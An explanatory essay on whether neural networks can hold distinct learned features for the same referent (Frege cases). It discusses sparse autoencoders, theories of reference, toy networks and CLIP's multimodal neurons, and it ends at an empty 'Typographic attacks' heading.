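# Frege cases in neural networks: distinct learned features that pick out the same referent

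## What is a Frege case, and what would count as one inside a neural network?

In a Frege case, a thinker has two representations of one thing but does not treat them as representing the same thing. For example, a woman may know her neighbour by sight and admire a novelist by name, without ever finding out that they are the same person. Philosophers named these cases after the German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925), whose work made them a lasting problem for theories of meaning. During training, artificial neural networks acquire internal states that respond to particular people, places and things. A single network may acquire more than one such state for the same entity, such as one that responds to its picture and another that responds to its written name. Whether this is a Frege case depends on how the rest of the network uses the two states.

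### Frege's puzzle and Frege's constraint

Frege's 1892 article "On Sense and Reference" starts from identity statements. "Hesperus" is an old name for the bright object that appears in the west after sunset, and "Phosphorus" for the one that appears in the east before sunrise. Both names have the same referent, the planet Venus. A referent is the thing in the world that a word or an internal representation stands for. Nobody learns anything from "Hesperus is Hesperus", but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" states something that astronomers had to discover. If a name contributed only its referent to a sentence, both sentences would mean that Venus is Venus, and it would be hard to explain how one of them could be informative.

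The lecture notes *Frege on sense and reference* reconstruct the argument from the premise that understanding a sentence means knowing its meaning. If the two sentences about Hesperus and Phosphorus had the same meaning, anyone who understood both would know that they did, and would know that if one is true, the other is too. But a person can understand both and know only that the trivial one is true. The sentences therefore differ in meaning, and since they differ only in a name, the meaning of a name cannot be the object it stands for.

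The argument depends mostly on the step about understanding, which many philosophers now reject. Gray's *Cognitive Significance* traces this doubt to work from the 1960s and 1970s on how names refer. Suppose a name refers to a man because a chain of uses leads back to the occasion when he was given it. Then a speaker can use both "Bob Dylan" and "Robert Zimmerman" without noticing that the two chains lead to the same man, and the names can mean the same without the speaker being able to tell. This undercuts the conclusion that the names differ in meaning, but the puzzle remains because we still have to explain why people react differently to them.

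Frege's answer was that a name has a sense as well as a referent. The sense, or mode of presentation, is the way the name presents its referent to a thinker, and names with the same referent can differ in sense. Frege compared the referent to the Moon, the sense to the image a telescope's lens forms inside the tube, and a person's private idea to the image on the retina. The image in the tube shows the Moon from only one standpoint, but several observers can use it, whereas each has a separate retinal image. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) applies the distinction between sense and referent to language models at the level of words and sentences. The internal states of one network are a smaller unit, and at first sight they seem more like retinal images than something several observers could share. So a network could contain a Frege case even if it contained nothing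 Frege would have called a sense.

The most widely applicable part of the argument is Frege's constraint. If a rational thinker accepts one thought about a thing and rejects another that attributes the same property to the same thing, then the thing is present to the thinker in two different ways, or under two modes of presentation. Salmon, in *Constraint with Restraint*, gives a stricter version and credits the label to Stephen Schiffer. This version also covers a thinker who merely withholds judgement, and it adds that the thinker does not take the two ways to be ways of thinking of a single thing. Salmon accepts the constraint, with qualifications, and also holds that the content of a name is simply its referent. One can therefore grant that Frege cases involve two modes of presentation without granting that modes of presentation are part of what words or thoughts mean. Almotahari and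 Gray (2020) go further and deny that Frege cases have the right structure to motivate a finer-grained notion of content.

A Frege case does not require two names. A course page of the Collège de France gives the example of a man who sees someone in a mirror who is in fact himself, and who thinks of that person differently from how he thinks of himself in the first person. Frege cases can also involve questions as well as assertions. In an example of Gray's, Smith grew up with Robert Zimmerman and has heard of the famous Bob Dylan, but doesn't know that they are the same man. To Smith, "Is Dylan a musician?" and "Is Zimmerman a musician?" are different questions. A pair of questions that differ only in the name is also one of the easiest things to give a network.

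The constraint applies to rational thinkers because uncertainty about whether two sentences agree in truth-value does not always reveal a difference of sense. In *Individuating Fregean sense*, Speaks notes that a person who knows no German may be unsure whether two German sentences agree in truth-value, and that a drunk or very tired person may be unsure about two sentences with the same sense. Speaks also discusses Saul Kripke's example of Peter, who hears the name "Paderewski" once for a pianist and once for a statesman, and wonders whether they are the same man. Peter has two representations but only one name, so representations cannot be counted by counting names.

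Speaks's deeper worry is that Frege's test is circular. To draw a conclusion about one person's sentences from another person's hesitation, we must already know which of their sentences have the same sense, which is what the test was supposed to determine. A test for networks can partly avoid this circularity because an investigator can identify the same internal state across runs by its location in the network, without appealing to its sense.

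### Activations, features and latents

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number at that position is the neuron's activation. Researchers once hoped to match each neuron with one concept, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift that followed, from neurons to directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, such as a lot of neuron 12 plus a little of neuron 40 minus some of neuron 7. To measure how strongly a direction is present, researchers multiply each activation by the matching entry in the pattern and add up the results. A layer has room for more directions than neurons if the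 directions may overlap slightly, which would let a network keep track of more things than it has neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, called superposition, as a hypothesis.

The word "feature" refers to different things in this research. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: individual neurons, directions, entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, and nodes in a circuit (a part of the network that produces some behaviour). For Frege cases, it works best to define a feature slightly more broadly, as a unit or direction in a network's activations that tracks something and that later computation can use.

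*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that merely carry information from states that hold it in a usable format, and both from states that the system actually uses. A person's heart rate, for example, carries information about excitement. The retina's output carries information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process it much further before that information is easy to extract. A state that carried information about Venus but affected nothing else in the network could not be one side of a Frege case, because it would never lead the network to do anything.

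Nobody can find directions by staring at the numbers. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one line:

*h* ≈ *Dz*, where *z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*)

- *h* is the list of the model's activations at one layer on one input.
- *W* and *b* are weights and offsets that the SAE learns. They turn *h* into one score for each entry in the dictionary.
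- σ is a simple function that sets low scores to zero.
- *z* is the list of scores that remain. It is usually several times as long as *h*, and nearly all of it is zero.
- *D* is the dictionary. Each column is one direction, and *z* gives the amount of each direction in the sum.

In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between *h* and *Dz* plus a penalty on the total size of *z*, which keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is an estimate of a feature in the model, and the estimate can be wrong. One known failure of SAEs, according to Barez and colleagues, is that several latents may encode the same or nearly the same concept. Two latents for Venus are therefore a reason to look for two features in the model, but they don't establish that it has two.

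The word "feature" is ambiguous in a second way. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use it both for a component of the model, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Two copies of a street map are two vehicles with the same content. A Frege case involves two vehicles and one referent, but Fregeans and their opponents disagree about whether it also involves two contents. Reporting two features for Venus leaves that question open if "features" means vehicles, but assumes the Fregean answer if it means contents.

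### Four conditions

Co-referring features are two distinct features with the same referent. They make a Frege case if all of the following hold.

1. Two features: the model itself contains both of them.
2. One referent: both stand for the same thing.
3. Separate routes: some inputs activate one without the other, and the reverse.
4. Different effects without identification: the features affect later computation differently, and the network does not treat them as standing for the same thing.

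A Frege case requires the model itself to have two features. An SAE can list two latents where the model computes with a single direction, and then the split comes from the SAE. Intervention is the best available check. Barez and colleagues recommend testing a feature for necessity (whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses), sufficiency (whether activating it alone produces the matching behaviour) and specificity (whether the effect matches that concept and no other). If removing a feature has little effect on the concept, another feature may have the same function.

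Separate features are a failure only if they share a referent, so a network should still have different features for Venus and Mars. A shared referent is hard to establish, even in Frege's own example. "Phosphorus" probably appears in a language model's training data far more often as the name of a chemical element than as the name of a star, so a feature that responds to the word may not stand for Venus. A feature for bright objects in the evening sky would not qualify either, since Venus is only one of them. Theories differ about what fixes a feature's referent, so some pairs of features will share a referent on one theory but not on another.

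A Frege case needs separate routes because two directions that always occur together in a fixed ratio act as one. Suppose that *u* and *v* always occur together, *u* with some strength *a* and *v* with *c* times that strength. Their joint contribution to the activations is *au* + *cav* = *a*(*u* + *cv*), which is a single direction, *u* + *cv*, with strength *a*. No input could then present the thing to the network in one way and not the other. Duplicated latents tend to activate together, according to Barez and colleagues, so requiring separate routes also helps to screen out a common artefact of SAEs.

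If two features for the same thing have the same effects on everything downstream, they are only redundant. A Frege case therefore requires different effects, but different effects are not enough. Gray observes that even people who know that Zimmerman is Dylan find it natural to read that "Zimmerman left Minnesota but Dylan arrived in New York", and odd to read the same sentence with the names exchanged. The two names affect these readers differently, but the readers are not in a Frege case, because if told that Dylan has a cold, they would agree that Zimmerman has one. Similarly, a network could have an image feature and a text feature for one person and use only the text feature when it spells the name, without this being a Frege case.

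Salmon's further clause excludes such cases, and the words "without identification" correspond to it. To apply the clause to a network, an investigator needs to know whether the network passes information from one feature to the other, or otherwise marks the two as representing the same thing. There is no single place to look, since Millikan (2021), in *Images of Identity*, names five ways a mind or brain might do the marking and adds that there are more.

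The information a state carries does not settle whether it misrepresents. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person in prism glasses that flip the visual image, who reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone's, so the information alone gives no grounds for calling the state a misrepresentation. Likewise, two features that carry equally good information about Venus are a Frege case because of how later computation uses them.

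Frege's constraint requires a thinker to be rational, and it is doubtful that a network can be. A weaker requirement, that the network give stable and sensible answers for each name taken alone, serves most of the same purpose. If the network answers at random, or if one of the names barely appeared in its training data, it resembles the person who knows no German, and a difference between its answers is evidence of noise or ignorance.

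### Hesperus and Phosphorus in a toy network

The conditions are easier to see in a network small enough to work through by hand. It has a feature H, whose activation is 1 when the input contains "Hesperus" and 0 otherwise, and a feature P, which does the same for "Phosphorus". Both features stand for Venus by stipulation. For each yes-or-no question, the network multiplies each activation by a downstream weight and adds the two products. It answers yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. "Visible at dawn" means visible at dawn at some time of year, and likewise for dusk, so the correct answer about Venus is yes to both.

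| Question | Weight from H | Weight from P | Score for "Hesperus" | Score for "Phosphorus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a planet? | +2 | +2 | +2 (yes) | +2 (yes) |
| Is it visible at dusk? | +3 | −2 | +3 (yes) | −2 (no) |
| Is it visible at dawn? | −2 | +3 | −2 (no) | +3 (yes) |

The network gives opposite outputs for the same question about the same planet, depending on which name the question uses. For Hesperus at dawn, it computes (−2 × 1) + (3 × 0) = −2 and outputs "no". For Phosphorus, it computes (−2 × 0) + (3 × 1) = 3 and outputs "yes".

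Identity questions contain two names, so the network needs a different rule for them. It multiplies the H activations for the two names, does the same with the P activations, adds the products and subtracts 0.5. For "Is Hesperus Hesperus?" the score is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) − 0.5 = 0.5, which means yes. For "Is Hesperus Phosphorus?" it is (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) − 0.5 = −0.5, which means no. The network accepts the trivial identity, rejects the informative one, and meets all four conditions.

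Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what it causes, can show the dependence. Replacing the activations from the "Hesperus" run (H = 1, P = 0) with those from the "Phosphorus" run (H = 0, P = 1) changes the answer about dawn from no to yes.

Now change the weights and leave the features as they are.

| Question | Weight from H | Weight from P | Score for "Hesperus" | Score for "Phosphorus" |
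|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a planet? | +2 | +2 | +2 (yes) | +2 (yes) |
| Is it visible at dusk? | +3 | +3 | +3 (yes) | +3 (yes) |
| Is it visible at dawn? | +3 | +3 | +3 (yes) | +3 (yes) |

If the identity rule also changes, so that the network adds H and P for each name and then multiplies the two sums, "Is Hesperus Phosphorus?" scores (1 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.5, and the answer is yes. The model still has two features with the same referent and separate routes of activation, and an SAE might well find a latent for each. But the same patch as before changes no answer, because everything downstream depends only on the sum of H and P, which makes the second feature redundant.

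Another way to remove the Frege case, without changing the first table, is to add a link that copies each feature's activation to the other before any question reaches the weights. Either name then produces H = 1 and P = 1. The dawn score is −2 + 3 = 1 and the dusk score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the network answers yes to both questions under both names. It also answers yes to "Is Hesperus Phosphorus?", because the original identity rule gives (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5. An investigator who looked only at the unequal weights leading out of H and P would miss the link and wrongly conclude that the network still has a Frege case.

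It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and call two features redundant when they are not. In the first network, "Is it a planet?" gets the same score under both names, so somebody who tried only that question would report redundancy. But two features are redundant only if they are interchangeable in every downstream use, so a few matching answers are weak evidence for it. One stable difference refutes redundancy, though a Frege case also requires that nothing in the network connects the two features as features of one thing.

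## What does a feature refer to, and when do two features refer to the same thing?

In the toy network, H and P stood for Venus by stipulation, but stipulation can't settle what a feature in a trained model refers to. Researchers can observe when the feature activates and how altering it changes the output, but philosophers disagree about how such facts give an internal state a referent.

The best-known test case comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. When they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article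 on the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, no other latent had a higher average activation. When they held the latent at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This last result is some evidence that the model uses the latent's direction, so it is reasonable to speak of a Golden Gate Bridge feature.

The feature might stand for the bridge itself, but it could also stand for the words people use for the bridge, or for a loose cluster of things centred on it. A philosopher's essay on interpretability, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, gives a similar example of a vision model that seems to represent dogs but may only represent fluffy-looking things.

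### Four accounts of what fixes a referent

On the simplest account, which is causal, a feature stands for whatever reliably activates it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature would then refer to a cluster of landmarks, since other landmarks activate it too. The account also leaves no room for mistakes. A photograph of Lisbon's red suspension bridge, which looks much like the Golden Gate Bridge, might well activate the feature. We would naturally say that the model had mistaken one bridge for the other, but on the causal account the feature stands for either bridge, so the model has made no mistake. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recounts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1987 argument that causes alone do not determine what a state represents.

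In an informational version, a feature stands for whatever its activation is evidence of. This version is no more selective. Almost every text about the bridge is also about San Francisco, so the feature's activation is at least as good evidence of the city as of the bridge. When the input is text, the activation may be even better evidence of the words "Golden Gate".

Teleosemantic accounts appeal to history to allow for mistakes. A state represents what the mechanism that produces it was selected to track, just as a heart is for pumping blood even when it fails to pump. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), the mechanism must have the right history of selection, and the rest of the system must use the state in the right way. In a network, training takes the place of natural selection. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature survived training because it helped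 the model with texts about that bridge, its response to the Lisbon photograph is an error.

But training on text rewards a model for predicting words, so one could argue that the feature was selected to track words. One could also argue that it was selected to track the bridge, because facts about the bridge explain why texts about it continue as they do. If the weaker responses to other landmarks also helped with prediction, they may be part of the feature's function, which makes the cluster a candidate referent again.

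If what a feature refers to depends on its history, then experiments on a model also cannot settle what its features stand for unless we know how the model was trained. Donald Davidson imagined "Swampman", a being physically identical to an ordinary person but without any past. On a strictly historical theory, Swampman's states represent nothing. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that a new Swampman would not immediately have settled content. By the same reasoning, if randomly generated weights happened to match Claude 3 Sonnet's exactly, the new model's features would at first have no settled referents, even though they would pass every test that the original's features pass.

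Another approach looks at what the model does with the feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies a narrow version, interpreting a latent by the words or pieces of words it makes more likely in the output. One criterion for counting a latent as semantic is that the ten it promotes most are mostly variants of one another, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". This method might suggest that the Golden Gate Bridge feature refers to the words rather than the bridge. A broader version, called inferential role, includes everything the model uses the feature to infer, such as that the bridge is in California and that people can drive across it. Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) separates inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world. Some of the philosophers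 Søgaard discusses hold that language models have only the inferential kind.

If a feature's whole inferential role fixed its referent, two features with different downstream effects could never share a referent. Frege cases would then be impossible by definition, and the toy network's H and P would refer to two different planets. To allow Frege cases, an account based on inferential role must let only part of the role, or something outside the model, fix the referent.

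Human use of names is an obvious candidate for what determines a feature's referent. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a logic student called Luke who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which falsely credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, but when he repeats the sentence he says something false about Peano. The name refers to Peano because its history in Luke's community goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a language model's training texts also have such histories, whether or not the model has access to them. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the way required to inherit a referent.

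Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names in a model's output do inherit their referents. On Saul Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Koch assumes that models have no intentions, but thinks the point of the intention is to keep later uses continuous with earlier ones. Training can do that without an intention, because it shapes a model to use words as its training texts do. Koch also considers Gareth Evans's rival account, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. In a model, that information would be statistics about the words around the name, which come from people writing about the thing itself.

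Green's reply, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. People use words to describe things they can see, to apologise and to warn. Green doubts that a model can describe things it sees, and notes that Koch does not credit models with the abilities needed to apologise or warn. The point about sight is weaker for a model like Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts pictures. Green still agrees that the names refer, but for the simpler reason that a model produces words in a way that is sensitive to grammar. Similarly, a person can utter a Swahili sentence without knowing what it means, and the words keep their usual meaning. Green also accepts that some names will be ambiguous. If the training data contain "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate, context will settle which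 one an output refers to in some cases, but in others nothing will settle it.

This argument concerns words in a model's output, and the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" could refer to the bridge even if no feature inside the model did. Extending the argument to features requires a further assumption, that a feature takes on the referent of a name when its function is to process that name. This is plausible for a feature that responds to text, but a feature that responds only to pictures has no name to take a referent from. Any link it has to the bridge comes through photographs. An image feature and a text feature could therefore share a referent because two different histories lead back to the same object. Søgaard takes a similarly mixed view, in which chains of communication are a natural way to fix what proper names refer to, and a model's internal map of concepts is a natural way to fix what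 colour words refer to.

Accounts that appeal to history fit the four conditions best, because they let two features share a referent and still behave differently. But they also make it hardest to establish a feature's referent by experiment.

### Named after their strongest activations

Researchers rarely apply any of these theories when they name a feature. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which researchers collect the examples that activate a latent most strongly, summarise them, and have a language model turn the summary into a short label. The paper treats these labels as aids to the reader rather than definitive names.

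*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post criticizing the Claude work, warns that names chosen this way give a false sense of security. It says the Golden Gate Bridge feature usually activates on text that is irrelevant to the bridge. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers, Templeton and colleagues, who had another model rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0, for text irrelevant to the label, to 3, for text that the label cleanly identifies. The strongest activations fit the label very well, and the fit worsened as activations weakened.

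Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations, with different consequences for reference. Activation strength might measure confidence, in which case a weak activation is a tentative identification of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the feature still refers to the bridge. It might instead measure how closely something is related to a central example, in which case the feature looks more like a cluster. The SAE may also have failed to separate two of the model's features, so that some of the weak activations belong to something else. Finally, the label may be slightly wrong.

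Their more practical reply is that weak activations don't matter much. The largest activations have the most effect on behaviour, and setting the smallest to zero can improve the fit with the label without making the SAE much worse at reconstructing the model's activations. This is a reasonable defence of the name as a description of what the feature does at full strength, but it is less convincing as an account of what the feature stands for. Reconstructing activations well is not the same as preserving behaviour, and many small effects can add up. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that the strength of an SAE activation is not well understood, and by default its method records only whether a latent is active.

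A feature's strongest activations may also make it look clearer than it is. *From What to How* (2025) found that in CLIP, a model for images and text, the clarity of an SAE component correlated best with the average of its five strongest activations. Features with higher peak activations are therefore easier to name, and probably more likely to appear as published examples.

A label can also fail because the feature doesn't respond to texts that fit it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight latents whose labels scored above 0.9 on an automated test, but which responded to none of the new texts written to match those labels. For three of the eight, the way the new texts began may be the reason. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), an existing label described one latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, but the word "Hates" in film titles was what activated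 it.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature did much better, responding strongly to all the foreign-language sentences about the bridge. A shared label is weak evidence that two features have the same referent, because one may respond to the bridge and the other to a phrase that often occurs in texts about it.

### Individuals, kinds, extensions and associations

Even when their labels are accurate, two features can be related in several ways that are easy to confuse. In the table below, the extension of a term is the set of things it applies to.

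| Relation | Example of a pair of features | Same referent? |
|---|---|---|
| Same individual | One for "Hesperus", one for "Phosphorus" | Yes |
| Same kind | One for pictures of jets, one for the word "jet" | Yes, if both stand for the kind |
| Same extension | One for animals with hearts, one for animals with kidneys | Disputed |
| Association | One for Paris, one for the Eiffel Tower | No |

"Same kind" here means that both features stand for one kind, such as bridges. Features for the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge have different referents, even though both are bridges. A feature for a kind also has a different referent from a feature for a member of that kind. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for popular tourist attractions that responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. A mention of the Golden Gate Bridge can activate both this feature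 and a Golden Gate Bridge feature, but only the second could refer to the bridge.

A stock example in philosophy supposes that every animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. Features for these two properties share a referent if a feature refers to the set of things that have the property, but not if it refers to the property itself, because having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. The second view is safer for Frege cases, since a network that treated hearts and kidneys differently would not be treating one thing as two.

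Most published pairs of image and text features concern kinds or other general categories, such as "sky" or "jet", whereas Frege's example concerned a single planet. Frege's puzzle also arises for kinds. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub, and a person who doesn't know this can believe that furze burns well while doubting that gorse does. Koch's argument also applies to kinds. Following Kripke, Koch holds that someone can introduce the word "gold" for whatever substance certain samples are made of, and that others can then pass the word on like a name. Two features could come to refer to the same kind through separate histories, just as they could come to refer to the same planet.

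Kinds require more evidence, though, because they can overlap without being the same. An image feature might respond only to fighter jets in flight, while a text feature responds to every kind of jet aircraft and to jets of water as well. A network that treated the two differently might be right to do so. "Sky" is harder still, since an image feature with that label may track a pale area at the top of a picture, which is not what the word means. The size of the SAE also affects how finely it divides a subject. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Researchers should check that two features for a kind cover roughly the same things before calling them co-referring.

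### Why correlation is not enough

Looking for pairs of features that activate together can miss features that refer to the same thing, though researchers have used this method to match image features with text features. Suppose a model has one feature for the name "Paris", one for the name "Eiffel Tower" and one for pictures of the tower. A researcher runs the model on 1,000 pages of illustrated travel guides, and then on 1,000 separate inputs that each contain either text or a picture but not both.

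| Inputs | First feature | Second feature | Both active | Only first | Only second | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guides | "Paris" | "Eiffel Tower" | 60 | 40 | 20 | 880 | 0.64 |
| Travel guides | Picture of the tower | "Eiffel Tower" | 60 | 40 | 20 | 880 | 0.64 |
| Separate texts and pictures | Picture of the tower | "Eiffel Tower" | 0 | 100 | 80 | 820 | −0.10 |

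For two features that are each either on or off, the correlation is

(*both* × *neither* − *only first* × *only second*) / √(*first on* × *first off* × *second on* × *second off*)

In the travel guides, this gives (60 × 880 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920), or about 0.64, for both pairs. Because the four counts are identical, no statistic computed from them can distinguish the pair that stands for a city and a tower in it from the pair that stands for a single tower.

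In the last row, by contrast, the features for the picture and the name still share a referent, but their correlation is now slightly negative because the new inputs never show a picture and a name together. The two features in a Frege case must have separate routes of activation, so a strict search for correlated pairs would discard the pairs that meet this requirement.

Inputs that activate only one of the two features are better evidence. Many of the 40 travel-guide pages that activate only the "Paris" feature will be about the Louvre or the Métro rather than the tower. The 40 pages that activate only the picture feature should still show the tower. Near misses, such as the about half-size replica of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas, are also useful. If the picture feature responds just as strongly to the replica, even when the surroundings make the location obvious, the feature may stand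 for a shape rather than for the tower in Paris.

Activation patching can provide evidence about how a model uses a feature. Suppose the model reads a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower, and a researcher replaces the "Eiffel Tower" feature with the "Paris" feature. If the answer is then about the city, the two features probably have different referents. Replacing the "Eiffel Tower" feature with the picture feature should give an answer that is still about the tower, though in a Frege case the model may give one height with the name feature and another with the picture feature. Both answers are about the same tower if its height determines whether each one is right.

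Training records could help settle whether the two features have the same referent, if researchers can trace which examples shaped each one. If both refer to the tower in Paris, mostly photographs of that tower should have shaped the picture feature, and mostly passages written about it should have shaped the text feature. If photographs of the replica in Las Vegas did more to shape the picture feature, the two features have different referents on a historical account, even if they often activate together.

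## What did the multimodal neurons in CLIP show?

Evidence that a network can use one feature for both a thing's picture and its written name goes back to 2021. In January of that year, OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In March, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported that single neurons in CLIP responded to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and pictures of its written name. The best known of these neurons responds to Spider-Man.

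### Two encoders

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder does the same for a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. At each step they took a batch of *N* images with their *N* captions and scored every possible pairing by the similarity of the two embeddings:

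similarity = (*i* · *t*) / (|*i*| |*t*|)

Here *i* is the image's embedding and *t* is the caption's. The score is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Training raised the scores of the *N* real pairs and lowered the scores of the *N*² − *N* wrong pairings. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step included about a billion wrong pairings.

The trained model can sort pictures into categories it was never specifically trained to recognise. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a spider", and picks the caption that scores highest with the picture. The two encoders share no neurons, and the model combines their outputs only when it scores a caption against a picture.

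The image encoder learned to read without anyone setting out to teach it, probably because writing in a picture is often a good clue to the caption.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues examined the image encoders of several CLIP models, focusing on a mid-sized one called RN50x4. They mainly used dataset examples and feature visualization. Dataset examples are the images that activate a neuron most, out of many run through the model. Feature visualization adjusts an image step by step to increase the neuron's activation, which produces a picture of what the neuron responds to. The researchers also turned English words into images and recorded which words had the strongest effect.

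The Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in the penultimate layer, appeared among the dataset examples. The researchers compared it with a cell in a human brain and a face-detecting neuron in Inception v1, an older image network.

| Input | Cell in a patient's brain | Neuron 244 in CLIP | Neuron 483 in Inception v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Halle Berry, in or out of costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | People's faces |
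| Drawings | Halle Berry | Spider-Man, and spider-themed icons | No significant response |
| Pictures of writing | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and some other words | No significant response |

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that CLIP's Spider-Man neuron also responds to Peter Parker. Many characters in the stories are in a Frege case about the two, since they know both without knowing that they are the same person. The neuron also responds to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, so it may respond to Peter Parker only because he appears in the same stories, and not because CLIP has identified him as Spider-Man.

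### The Halle Berry cell

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues described the human cell in this comparison in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. In one patient, a cell in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. According to Scientific American, the cell responded to the masked Berry if the patient knew who it was.

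This suggests that such cells depend on what the patient thinks a picture shows. Another recording supports this. One patient identified photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple as the Sydney Opera House. A group of cells too close together for the electrode to separate responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". This is the reverse of a Frege case, because the patient treated two things as one.

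Only a minority of the cells responded to both pictures and names. Of the 132 units that responded to any picture, eight responded selectively to a person and to that person's name, although Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed no names in three of their 21 sessions. The share was higher in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, where 86 of 314 selective units responded to both a picture and the matching written name. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) estimate that the sets of cells activated by two pictures of the same person overlap by about 80%, while those activated by a picture and the written name overlap by only about 40%. They suggest that this partial overlap lets people recognise that a picture and a name belong to the same person and still tell the picture from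 the name. If they are right, a brain can avoid a Frege case without using the same cells for everything it represents about a person.

### One feature with an unclear referent

The Spider-Man neuron is close to the opposite of a Frege case. A Frege case requires two features for the same referent, but here the costume and the written word activate a single feature through different paths in the network. Any later computation that uses only this neuron has to treat the two inputs alike.

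CLIP could still have a second Spider-Man feature, perhaps a direction that responds only to the costume. The discovery of neuron 244 doesn't count against this, because a search through single neurons can miss features. CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with combinations of neurons, not with a neuron for each person. Features for places can be harder still to find. OpenAI staff ran their own photographs through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify those taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. Yet they found no "San Francisco" neuron, and the city didn't seem to break down into units such as "California" and "city" either. They concluded that CLIP probably represented the information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

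Goh and colleagues use "text" to mean writing that appears inside an image, such as a photographed sign. Neuron 244 is in the image encoder, so a caption typed into the text encoder never reaches it. The text encoder has its own internal states for "spider", and only the final similarity score connects them to the picture. Goh and colleagues considered this connection less interesting because CLIP is trained directly to make it. It is at least as interesting for Frege cases, because a picture and a typed name enter different networks and so must activate different features. Later researchers have trained SAEs on CLIP to compare such features.

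It is also hard to say what neuron 244 stands for. It could be Spider-Man, spiders, or anything with a spider theme, and on a simple causal account it would stand for all of these. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, and found that many respond weakly to associated things. A Barack Obama neuron, for example, responds to Michelle Obama. A Donald Trump neuron has a clearer focus. The researchers labelled about 650 images by hand, and more than 90% of those that activated it most strongly (above 30 standard deviations) were related to Trump, though an image can be related to Trump without showing him.

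Some neurons seem to respond to different things because those things have similarly spelled names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another responds to angels, the words "Los Angeles" and California on a map. If similar spelling can make one neuron respond to inputs with different referents, a shared neuron is poor evidence that two inputs have the same referent.

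### Typographic attacks

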